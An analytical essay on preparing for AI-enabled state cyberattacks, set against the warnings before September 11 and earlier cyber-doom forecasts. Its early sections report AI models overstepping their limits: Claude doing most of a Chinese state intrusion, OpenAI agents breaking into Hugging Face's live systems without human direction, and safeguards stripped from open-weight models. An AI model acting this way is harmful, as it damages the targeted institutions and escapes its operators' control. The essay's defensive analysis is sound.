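# Preparing for AI-enabled state cyberattacks: the warnings, the evidence and the case for acting early

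## The argument for preparing early and the terms it uses

Governments have broken into one another's computer systems for decades, mostly to steal information. In the past few years, some of their hackers have begun using AI models for parts of this work. Throughout 2026, officials, AI companies and researchers have warned that these attacks could become far more damaging and that defenders have little time to prepare.

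The warnings raise the question of when a defender should pay for protection against an attack that has not yet happened. A hospital that replaces its old computers this year spends money it could have spent on nurses. If it waits, it will know more about the threat and may find that it never needed the new computers, but it may also be attacked while it is still using the old ones.

People who want to act early reason roughly as follows:

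1. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, can do much of the work of an intrusion.
2. States have reason to use them for it.
3. The capability will spread within months from the few companies that reach it first.
4. Defenders need longer than that to prepare.
5. So preparation must begin before anyone has proof of serious harm.

Steps one to four are factual claims, and evidence could disprove any of them. The conclusion depends on all four, and also on a judgement about cost that is not on the list.

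### Flaws, fixes and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

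In an invented example, a water company's engineers log in from home through a remote-access program. The program has a flaw that makes it skip the password check in some circumstances. An intruder who discovers the flaw can get in, but at first reaches only one engineer's laptop. Over the next few days, the intruder finds an administrator's password in a shared file and moves from machine to machine until they can reach both the customer records and the pump controls. They then copy the records or stop the pumps. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a test of AI models as attackers by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides the same process into seven stages. Three are enough here: finding a way in, widening access, and taking data or doing damage.

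Suppose the maker releases a patch. The water company is no safer until somebody installs it, and may be less safe, because anyone who studies the patch can work out where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed how cheap this has become. It tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its files outside the developer's control. Starting from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users, the model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

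Many intruders don't need zero-days. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw no rise in their use as of September, and guessed that flaws already several years old were giving attackers enough to exploit.

### How much of the work a model can do

The AI models relevant here work as agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. An agent can scan a network, read the result, decide what to try next and try it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this skill in simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Meserole (2026), the head of an AI industry body, told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved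 one of AISI's complex networks by June 2026. But the simulated networks have no staff hunting for the intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results overstate how well a model would do against a well-guarded target.

Real intrusions fill part of that gap. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack 30 institutions. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work while the humans mostly supervised, according to Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself*. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of attacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use, lists AI as doing attack work in none of its 27 cases for 2024, 13 of 80 for 2025, and 79 of 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. These are counts of published reports, so growing interest in the subject may explain some of the rise. AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the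 record's 289 cases and assisted a human in 197.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, makes the best case for doubt. It calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and cites the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, where one capable operator used AI tools throughout but still directed every stage. That description still fits how most attackers work fairly well, but it no longer fits what AI is able to do. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there without human direction.

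This first step would be less convincing if agents that succeed in simulated networks kept failing in monitored ones, or if human operators continued to steer every stage of an attack even as the models improved.

### What states want from an intrusion

States hack because it costs less than the alternatives, works at a distance and can be denied. Attribution means judging who carried out an intrusion, and with how much confidence. It is seldom certain, and CSIS expects AI to make it harder by erasing the coding habits and language mistakes that analysts rely on. North Korea also hacks for money, and CSIS estimates the proceeds at about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

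Apart from those done for money, state cyber operations fall into three kinds. Espionage means secretly copying information. Placing access in advance means getting into a system and staying there in case of a later conflict, without wanting to harm it now. Disruption means stopping or damaging a system. All three can begin with the same flaw in the water company's remote-access program, and the engineer who discovers the intruder often cannot tell which one the intruder intends.

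The word "crisis" is best kept for disruption that deprives many people of something they need, such as power, clean water or hospital care. A theft of secrets can be a grave loss without being a crisis in this sense. Gaining access to a system before an attack is not a crisis either, though it leaves the attacker with much less to do. Axios noted in an article on what a major AI-enabled attack would look like that Chinese government-linked hackers have already gained access to critical US systems. In the same article, Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worried that AI would help adversaries get into such systems faster, cut the power and perhaps disable the backups.

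States can use AI models as extra labour, since skilled hackers are scarce and agents let the same team work on more targets. According to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, the hackers breached US agencies in late 2026 with a tool named Artex, and US officials think AI most likely let them carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Meserole expects attacks to spread for the same reason to small water, energy and health operators, which skilled attackers used to pass over as not worth the effort.

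The attraction may be weaker than it looks. CSIS judges that Russia and China have so far used AI only to refine abilities they already had, and that the larger gains go to mid-level groups that are competent enough to check a model's output but short of staff. The security firm CrowdStrike found that building AI into LAMEHUG, a Russian malware family, did not make it more effective. Joe Lin, who runs a US company that builds offensive cyber tools, told reporters that fast automated attacks sacrifice stealth and depth, both of which spies value.

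There is therefore a strong case that states will use models for espionage. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used agents across the stages of an intrusion. The case for disruption is weaker, because a government that cuts off another country's water risks retaliation, and a better model does little to remove that risk unless it also hides who did it. States that have capable models but still leave their serious operations to human teams would be evidence against the second step. Hackers who hold access for years and never use it would be evidence against the fear of a crisis in particular, although hackers preparing for a war would also hold access without using it.

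### Four ways for a state to obtain a model

A state's hackers can sign up for a foreign company's model under a false name. This gives them access to some of the best models in the world, but the models run on the company's computers, where the company can monitor how they are used. Just Security points out that the group that used Claude was discovered and stopped only because it had chosen a model run this way.

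Attackers can instead download an open-weight model, and nobody can then see what they do with it or take it back. These models are often trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training offers little protection. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

A state can also steal a model's files. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Level 3 keeps out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic replied that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach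 US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

Finally, a state can use a model from its own country. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, examined seven Chinese developers and found that their systems "can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations." Some of that ability may come from American models. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA in accusing China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Meserole says distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the copy openly, any other attacker can use it too.

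How fast the capability spreads depends on the route. The usual measure is the lead, the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival or the public reaching it. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, similarly matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, with a closed model released that February. If a model is stolen, the lead is close to zero regardless of the gap measured in these tests.

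The claim of rapid spread would be wrong if the gap between open and frontier models widened again after a big jump at the frontier. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The gap was also larger on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. Chinese developers might stop releasing their best models openly, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to them. Either step would slow criminals abroad but would not keep the models from Chinese state hackers.

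### How long preparation takes

Preparation time is the time defenders need to find flaws, write fixes and install them. AI has made finding flaws faster. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. By that month, Anthropic had given the model to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. This arrangement, called early access, is meant to open a defenders' window, a period when defenders have a capability that most attackers lack.

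However, each disclosure leaves someone else with a patch to install, and installation is the slow part. A water company cannot restart its pump controls whenever a patch appears. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a joint call to action from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, singles out operational systems with long update cycles and old systems whose makers no longer support them. Defenders must also secure everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once, as CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) observes.

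This step of the argument would fail if organisations began installing serious patches faster than attackers caught up with the frontier. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes to bring this about by having frontier models find the flaws and experts use the same models to write and deploy the repairs. Defenders might also manage without repairing every flaw. Many of the most damaging exploits that Mythos Preview produced were chains of several flaws, and a company can break such a chain by, for example, isolating its pump controls from its office laptops.

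### Acting before there is proof

The conclusion follows from these claims by arithmetic. Suppose attackers get a dangerous capability six months after the first frontier model has it, and a defender needs ten months to prepare. A defender who starts as soon as the first model has it is exposed for four months. One who waits for a serious attack, which comes in month eight, is ready in month eighteen and has been exposed for twelve months. In general, if attackers get the capability *L* months after it first appears, and a defender starts preparing *s* months after it appears and needs *P* months, the defender is exposed for *s* + *P* − *L* months, or not at all if that number is negative. An attack that depends on the capability spreading cannot come before month *L*, so a defender who waits for one is exposed for at least *P* months.

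Exposure leads to harm only if an attack comes, so the value of preparing depends partly on how likely an attack is. If the chance of an attack during those months is 2 percent, the loss would be $100 million and preparing would halve that loss, then preparing is worth about $1 million. Nobody knows the chance of a state attack that would amount to a crisis. If the first serious attack were likely to be small and easy to undo, defenders could wait for it and learn from it without much harm.

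Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls from June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is decent evidence against a broad wave of AI-enabled crime over the summer. It is much weaker evidence about state attacks, because states mostly target agencies and companies, and their victims may not know that anyone has copied their files.

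There is less disagreement about what defenders should do. CSIS urges policymakers not to build policy around speculative worst cases, but it still recommends faster patching and tighter control over who can log in to which systems. The Five Eyes agencies, who think the timeline is months, recommend the same measures and admit that they are not new. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals. The decision is harder for expensive measures, such as replacing equipment that still works or shutting down a plant to install a patch, because it depends on how much weight a warning deserves before any damage has occurred.

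In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues that anyone who hopes to avert the worst outcomes will have to act "before the evidence is complete." Her main precedent is the run of warnings before September 11, 2001, and she also cites the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. She grants that not every warning calls for drastic action. But all her examples are disasters that happened, and to judge how often such warnings come true, a defender would also need examples of warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

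## 1996 to 2004: the warnings before September 11 and how they were received

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men from al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist group, hijacked four American airliners and crashed them into the World Trade Center, the Pentagon and a field in Pennsylvania, killing nearly 3,000 people. Long before Easterly, officials cited the warnings before September 11 as a reason to act early against computer attacks. The fullest account of those warnings comes from the 9/11 Commission (2004), a bipartisan inquiry that could read secret files and question Presidents Clinton and Bush. Its report records who received each warning, what the sender wanted and what the recipients did.

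### Airports and aircraft in the 1990s

In 1993 aviation officials rejected a proposal to ban all knives from aircraft cabins because metal detectors sensitive enough to find small blades would also have stopped many harmless passengers and lengthened the queues. The 9/11 Commission found that passengers could therefore still carry blades under four inches long.

In July 1995 the US intelligence agencies jointly predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as vulnerable. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report that judges the government's performance, praises this estimate as an excellent summary of the danger. But the list was so broad that it gave an airport manager little reason to think airports were at greater risk than most other places where Americans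 gather.

After an airliner crashed off New York in 1996, President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation security. The commission worried mainly about bombs and did not mention suicide hijackings. It criticised the lax screening of passengers and asked the FBI and CIA to supply the names of known terrorists so airlines could check for them. Four years later, the "no-fly" list of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, held 12 names, while the State Department's list of suspected terrorists held about 60,000. The FAA had some of the State Department's data but apparently found it too difficult to use, and the FAA's longtime security chief first heard of the State Department's list at a 9/11 Commission hearing in 2004.

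Some officials imagined a suicide hijacking. In 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed it as a possibility but judged it unlikely, because it would leave no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had run an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to shoot. They had no procedure for getting it, and the exercise ended without a solution.

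Stronger cockpit doors were proposed early in 2001. The head of the pilots' union's security committee replied that even a vault door would not help, since he would open it if a hijacker had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. His objection was reasonable, because the FAA taught crews to do as hijackers asked, land the plane and leave the rest to the police, and decades of hijackings suggested that this saved lives. A stronger door would have helped only if crews also had orders to keep it shut, and nobody would give such an order unless they believed that the hijackers meant to die. The airlines, whose approach one veteran FAA official summed up as "decry, deny and delay," also resisted the cost of new security rules in general.

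### Two appeals to a new administration

In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a bipartisan panel on national security, told the incoming government that its institutions had barely changed since the Cold War. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) recounts the panel's prediction that this left the country exceptionally exposed to a catastrophic terrorist attack. The panel wanted to reorganise the executive branch and create a new agency for homeland security. In May, President Bush put Vice President Cheney in charge of a review of national preparedness, but the review was only getting started in September.

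Clarke had kept his job under Bush. On 25 January, five days after the inauguration, he sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, asking for an urgent meeting of the cabinet-level officials known as the principals. He wanted them to decide whether al Qaeda was "a first order threat." He also wanted decisions on secret aid to Uzbekistan and to the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force fighting the Taliban regime that sheltered bin Laden. The memo also covered messages to the Taliban and Pakistan, money for the CIA, and a response to the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which had killed 17 sailors the previous October.

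Instead of answering the memo directly, Rice and her deputy passed its proposals to a committee of deputies, who wanted to settle policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan first. The administration did propose raising the CIA's counterterrorism funding by 27 percent. The principals finally met on al Qaeda on 4 September. That day Clarke wrote to Rice again, asking her to imagine a future with hundreds of Americans dead and officials wondering what they should have done earlier. With little discussion, the principals approved a draft directive to eliminate al Qaeda, a strategy that Rice and her colleagues expected to take about three years. They also agreed that they needed an armed Predator drone, which was not ready.

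Clarke had to wait seven months for a meeting, but he conceded that his advice would not have prevented the September 11 attacks even if the government had followed it at once. Most of the advice concerned Afghanistan and its neighbours, and some of the hijackers were already in the United States.

### The summer of 2001

From the spring of 2001, the intelligence agencies collected more reports of a coming al Qaeda attack than ever before. The 9/11 Commission took the title of its chapter on that summer, *The System Was Blinking Red*, from George Tenet, the CIA director. The warnings prompted a good deal of action abroad. The State Department closed its embassy in Yemen, the navy moved ships out of Bahrain, and police and intelligence services went after al Qaeda cells in 20 countries.

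The warnings led to very little action inside the United States. On 5 July 2001 Clarke called in the domestic agencies, including the immigration service, the coast guard and the FAA. Those present recalled being told not to pass on what they heard. The immigration official asked for a summary she could share with her field offices and never got one. Agencies working overseas had practised responses to a vague threat and could start on them without further orders, but the domestic agencies had no such plan and nobody told them to make one.

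In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters and to two colleagues in New York about the number of suspicious people attending flight schools in Arizona. He asked them to compile a list of flight schools, contact the schools, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies, and seek permission to look at applicants' visa records. None of these steps would have required much time or money. Nobody acted on his requests, and the managers he had addressed did not see the memo until after the attack. The agent was thinking more of bombs on planes than of suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission doubts that a quick response would have uncovered the plot.

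The best-known warning is the intelligence brief that Bush received on 6 August 2001, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." CIA analysts wrote it because he had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda and the first about an attack inside the country. Most of the evidence dated from 1997 to 1999. The analysts mentioned possible hijackings, surveillance of buildings in New York and about 70 related FBI investigations, but recommended no action. Bush told the Commission that he found the number of investigations heartening, and no meeting followed the brief. Zegart points out that the people watching the New York buildings were Yemeni tourists, and that the analysts left out the Phoenix memo.

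Ten days later, immigration officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, for overstaying his visa. He could barely fly, but had paid a Minnesota flight school to teach him to take off and land a Boeing 747. The local FBI agents suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search his laptop, but the warrant they sought required evidence that he worked for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters ruled that this was not enough. When a headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people worked up, the supervisor there agreed and said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

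Tenet learned of Moussaoui's arrest on 23 August in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." He considered it the FBI's case and did not raise it with the White House. The FBI told the FAA about the arrest on 4 September but left out the agent's suspicion of a hijacking. On 13 September British intelligence learned that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp, evidence that would have been enough for the warrant.

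In January 2000 the CIA watched Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the men who later attacked the Pentagon, attend an al Qaeda meeting in Malaysia, and learned that Mihdhar had a US visa. In March it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. More than 50 CIA officials had access to this information, according to Zegart's Hoover Institution essay *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, which also applies the lesson to cyberattacks. The CIA put neither man on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI analyst then asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar but marked the request "Routine," which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a terrorism lead. Both men had been using their real names. The FBI found Mihdhar's San Diego address within hours of the attack, according to Zegart's series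 of blog posts, *9/11*.

### The four failures and the 23 missed opportunities

The 9/11 Commission sorted what had gone wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The commissioners used "imagination" to mean a routine that any office could follow, rather than a gift for forecasting. Since Pearl Harbor, US analysts had developed a method for anticipating surprise attacks: think through how an enemy might strike, work out what signs the preparations would produce, collect information on those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. Nobody applied it to hijacked aircraft. Anyone who had would soon have noticed that al Qaeda lacked suicide operatives able to fly large jets. Analysts would then have looked for suspects taking flying lessons, and the reports from Phoenix and Minneapolis would have reached people who were expecting them.

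The policy response was out of proportion to the danger. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, and both administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically unthinkable. They warned the Taliban four times but did not carry out the threat. Capabilities were weak because the government was using agencies built for the Cold War. The air defence command, for instance, planned for hijacked planes arriving from overseas, and the FBI could not connect what its field agents knew to national priorities. Management failed because nobody was in charge of cases that crossed agencies and borders. In a 1998 memo, Tenet declared "We are at war" with al Qaeda. The head of the National Security Agency thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else.

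Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, admired the history in the 9/11 Commission's report but was unpersuaded by its diagnosis. In his review essay, *The 9/11 Commission Report* (Falkenrath, 2004), he objected that the four failures the commission identified do not explain how different policies would have prevented the attack, or which officials were responsible.

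Zegart, a political scientist, counts 23 occasions on which the CIA (11) or the FBI (12) might have disrupted the plot, and blames the agencies' culture, promotion rules and structure for every missed chance. *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* notes that not all experts accept organisation as the main cause. The count is also less damning than it sounds. The Commission listed only ten occasions, and seven of those concern Mihdhar, Hazmi and the meeting in Malaysia, so one early message to the FBI might have prevented several of these failures at once. None of the chances was certain to stop the attack. The commissioners doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would have been enough by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to get into the country. They thought that detaining the pair in late August might have disrupted the attack.

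The warnings differed in what a recipient could do with them. The 1995 estimate, most of the summer's threat reports and the August brief described a threat, but an official who believed every word would still have had to work out a response. The knife ban, the request for terrorists' names, the Phoenix memo and the request to search the laptop each called for an action that an existing office could have taken within weeks or months at modest cost. Clarke's memo and the Hart-Rudman proposals fall in between because they called for actions that would take years.

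Officials neglected the simple precautions because of ordinary obstacles, such as airport queues, a legal standard, an awkward database or an unread memo. Few had weighed the threat and dismissed it. This is the most useful lesson for anyone preparing for another kind of attack, and the record supports it more than the popular account, in which leaders heard a clear warning and ignored it.

The government had handled warnings better in late 1999 than it did in the summer of 2001, when nearly everything was secret. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and a US customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks the FBI shared what it knew, and local police and airport managers received intelligence they had never seen before. The Commission attributes this to nerves about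 the millennium and, at least as much, to widespread news coverage of the arrests.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

The opposing account begins with Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which the commissioners quote at the start of their judgement. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that points to the coming attack, from noise, the much larger body of evidence that is misleading or irrelevant. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but beforehand it has several possible meanings.

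Threat reporting in 2001 contained a lot of noise. In May alone, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy, a hostage-taking abroad, a cell in Canada and attacks on London, Boston and New York. They braced for an attack on 4 July, and nothing happened. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wondered whether bin Laden was only testing American reactions. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands, so one about suicide hijackings would have been hard to spot. Even with hindsight, the Commission could not say for certain that the summer's reports concerned the September 11 plot.

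Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, had argued since the 1970s that such failures will recur no matter how well an agency is run. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and leaders interpret it according to what they already believe. The remedies also have drawbacks. For example, leaders soon stop listening to analysts who always report the worst case. Shortly after the attack, Betts wrote that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures." Zegart quotes this and replies that the American agencies were nowhere near the best.

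Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, went further when he reviewed the Commission's report for the New York Times in August 2004. He thought its narrative pointed to a conclusion the commissioners had avoided, namely that a government can hardly ever act effectively against something that has not happened before, because it cannot guard against every conceivable disaster. He expanded the argument into a book. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, summarises the book's argument that there are strong limits on preventing surprise attacks, that the country has probably reached them, and that reforms may cure some problems while making others worse. Posner's case is strong against the idea that a reorganised government would have foreseen the attack, but weaker as an explanation of the smaller omissions. The CIA could have put a man it had photographed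 at an al Qaeda meeting on an existing list without foreseeing anything new.

Psychologists' research on hindsight bias also supports the sceptics. In a typical experiment, one group reads about a risky situation and estimates the chance of an accident. A second group is also told that the accident happened, and estimates what it would have said beforehand. The second group gives higher estimates. When Bob Kerrey, a member of the 9/11 Commission, wrote that the attack could have been prevented, a critic in the Washington Examiner's *The 9/11 Commission Looks Backward* called his claim "hindsight bias in spades."

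Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, found a related error in surveys of students at Harvard and the Wharton School between 2002 and 2004. More than half said their estimate of the risk of terrorism was no higher than it had been before September 11. Insurers, however, raised their prices sharply after the attack. Chicago's airports had paid $125,000 for $750 million of cover, and afterwards they paid $6.9 million for $150 million, about 276 times as much per dollar insured. The students had probably forgotten how little they used to worry. Officials who told the Commission years later that they had sensed something terrible coming may have made a similar mistake, so what they wrote at the time is better evidence.

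Zegart (2007) traced 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, all published between 1991 and 2001. The agencies fully carried out 35 and did nothing about 268. Of the 340, 84 percent concerned four weaknesses that investigators also found after the September 11 attacks, including poor sharing of information. The weaknesses were therefore known before the attacks, though this does not show that fixing them would have stopped the plot.

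### Why a good alarm is usually false

Even an accurate alarm will usually be wrong if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that a major attack comes in one week out of 500, or roughly once a decade. The alarm sounds in 90 percent of the weeks in which an attack comes and in only 5 percent of the others. Over 10,000 weeks the results would be:

| | Weeks | Alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack comes | 20 | 18 |
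| No attack | 9,980 | 499 |
| Total | 10,000 | 517 |

Only 18 of the 517 alarms (3.5 percent) are genuine. An official who took every alarm seriously would be wrong about 28 times for each time they were right, and colleagues would probably stop listening well before a genuine one came.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack that week from 0.2 percent to 3.5 percent. If extra security would stop half of all attacks, and an attack costs $1 billion, it is worth spending up to about $17 million each time the alarm sounds. For an attack that costs $100 billion, Viscusi and Zeckhauser's rough figure for the damage on September 11, the limit rises to about $1.7 billion. Misjudging the scale of an attack can therefore matter more than false alarms, and even Clarke, the most worried man in the White House, wrote only of hundreds of deaths.

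The calculation also supports measures that work all the time. A locked cockpit door protects the plane even when no warning comes, and nobody has to decide whether to believe the latest report.

A sensible person's estimate of the risk should also jump after an attack. In an example from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, someone who puts the monthly risk at 1 in 200 should lower it to 1 in 210 after a month without an attack and raise it to 11 in 210 after an attack. Officials may therefore have been reasonable both to spend little in August 2001 and to spend a great deal in October.

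### Harm done by the reaction

The account should also include what officials did after the attack, because people who urge early action usually count only the harm done by waiting. By 2004 the US government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on counterterrorism. About three-quarters of the students in the surveys said they would accept racial profiling at airports if the alternative was an hour's queue. Although Posner had doubts about prevention, he argued in a later book for narrower constitutional rights during emergencies. A critic replied in *Weakening the Bill of Rights*, published in the Michigan Law Review, that Posner had passed over a long record of presidents abusing emergency powers.

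The Commission's history of the plot is less certain than its account of memos and meetings because it draws on statements by Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attack. The CIA tortured prisoners, and the New York Review of Books cites a May 2004 newspaper report that interrogators had waterboarded Mohammed. The government did not let the Commission see how he was held or investigate how interrogators treated him.

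The most damaging reaction was to start a war on the basis of a warning. In September 2002 Rice argued that the United States could not wait for certainty about Iraq's nuclear programme, because the smoking gun might be a mushroom cloud. American forces invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found neither nuclear weapons nor an active programme to build them.

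## 2012 to 2022: forecasts of a cyber September 11 and what followed

Unlike Easterly's examples, many warnings about cybersecurity have not come true. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects some early ones. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who said he could shut down America with $1 million and 20 people. In 2010 Richard Clarke co-wrote a book with a scenario in which a cyberattack cripples all US infrastructure within fifteen minutes and kills thousands. Clarke had been right about al Qaeda, so a person who is right about one threat can evidently be wrong, or at least very early, about another.

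### What Panetta and Coats said

The best-known forecast is *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), a speech Panetta gave to business executives in New York as defence secretary. He said a hostile state or extremist group could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He warned that several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor." He gave no date, but he called the time "a pre-9/11 moment" and said the attackers were already plotting. As evidence, he said intruders had got into some control systems that run American infrastructure. He also cited Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco two months earlier.

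Panetta's requests were more precise than his forecast. He wanted companies to be able to share threat information without fear of lawsuits, and baseline security standards for power plants, water treatment works and gas pipelines. He urged Congress to pass a comprehensive bill such as the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which the Senate blocked a month later. President Obama then ordered officials to draw up voluntary standards, and in 2015 Congress passed a narrower law on information sharing. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* called Panetta's speech "another helping of heated rhetoric."

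Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in a speech on 13 July 2018 that "the warning lights are blinking red again," recalling George Tenet's phrase from 2001. The transcript is in the Hudson Institute's *Dialogues on American Foreign Policy and World Affairs*. Most of the speech described things that were already happening, such as Russian efforts to divide Americans through social media. Coats briefly mentioned a crippling attack on infrastructure as a possibility, and gave examples only when his host later asked what kept him awake at night. His first answer was terrorists with nuclear weapons, and his second was "a cyber 9/11", such as a three-day failure of the New England power grid in January or an attack on banks that wiped out people's savings.

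Coats gave no date either. He wanted intelligence agencies to tell companies and the public more, software makers to build in better protection, and the public to check where their information came from. He also favoured punishing attackers. These proposals were not specific enough for anyone to judge later whether the country had carried them out.

His estimate of the harm from a winter blackout was reasonable. In February 2021 a storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. It is doubtful whether hackers could cause an outage that large.

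### The record

A forecast without a date can never strictly fail, but the ten years after Panetta's speech are a fair test. These are the main incidents:

| Incident | Who was behind it | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine power cut, December 2015 | Russia | 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Kyiv power cut, December 2016 | Russia | One substation, supplying perhaps 600,000 households | 75 minutes |
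| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | 500,000 computers in Ukraine, victims in 65 countries | Data lost for good; large firms took days or weeks to recover |
| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Russia | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | About nine months of undetected spying |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A criminal gang | A pipeline carrying about 45 percent of the US East Coast's fuel | About 5 days |
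| Viasat, February 2022 | Russia | Tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Weeks for some customers |

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer reconstructed the Ukrainian attacks up to 2017 from interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence, was behind both power cuts and NotPetya. In May 2014 it sent staff at Ukrainian energy companies an email about the railways with a malicious attachment, which somebody opened. The hackers needed another five months to reach the systems that control the physical equipment, and fourteen more to learn how to operate them. The companies noticed the intrusion months before the attack but did nothing. On 23 December 2015 the hackers disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' phone lines and deleted data to slow the repairs. Staff switched to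 manual control and restored power that evening, and the country lost about 0.015 percent of a day's electricity.

The attack a year later was more ambitious. Sandworm had written malware that could in theory have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting days, but it entered network addresses in the wrong order, so the damaging part failed. The engineers had also learned from the 2015 attack and switched to manual control faster.

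NotPetya did far more harm. Sandworm hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it then spread by itself, destroying the data on each machine it reached. Maschmeyer estimates that it cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of a year's GDP, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. NotPetya also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

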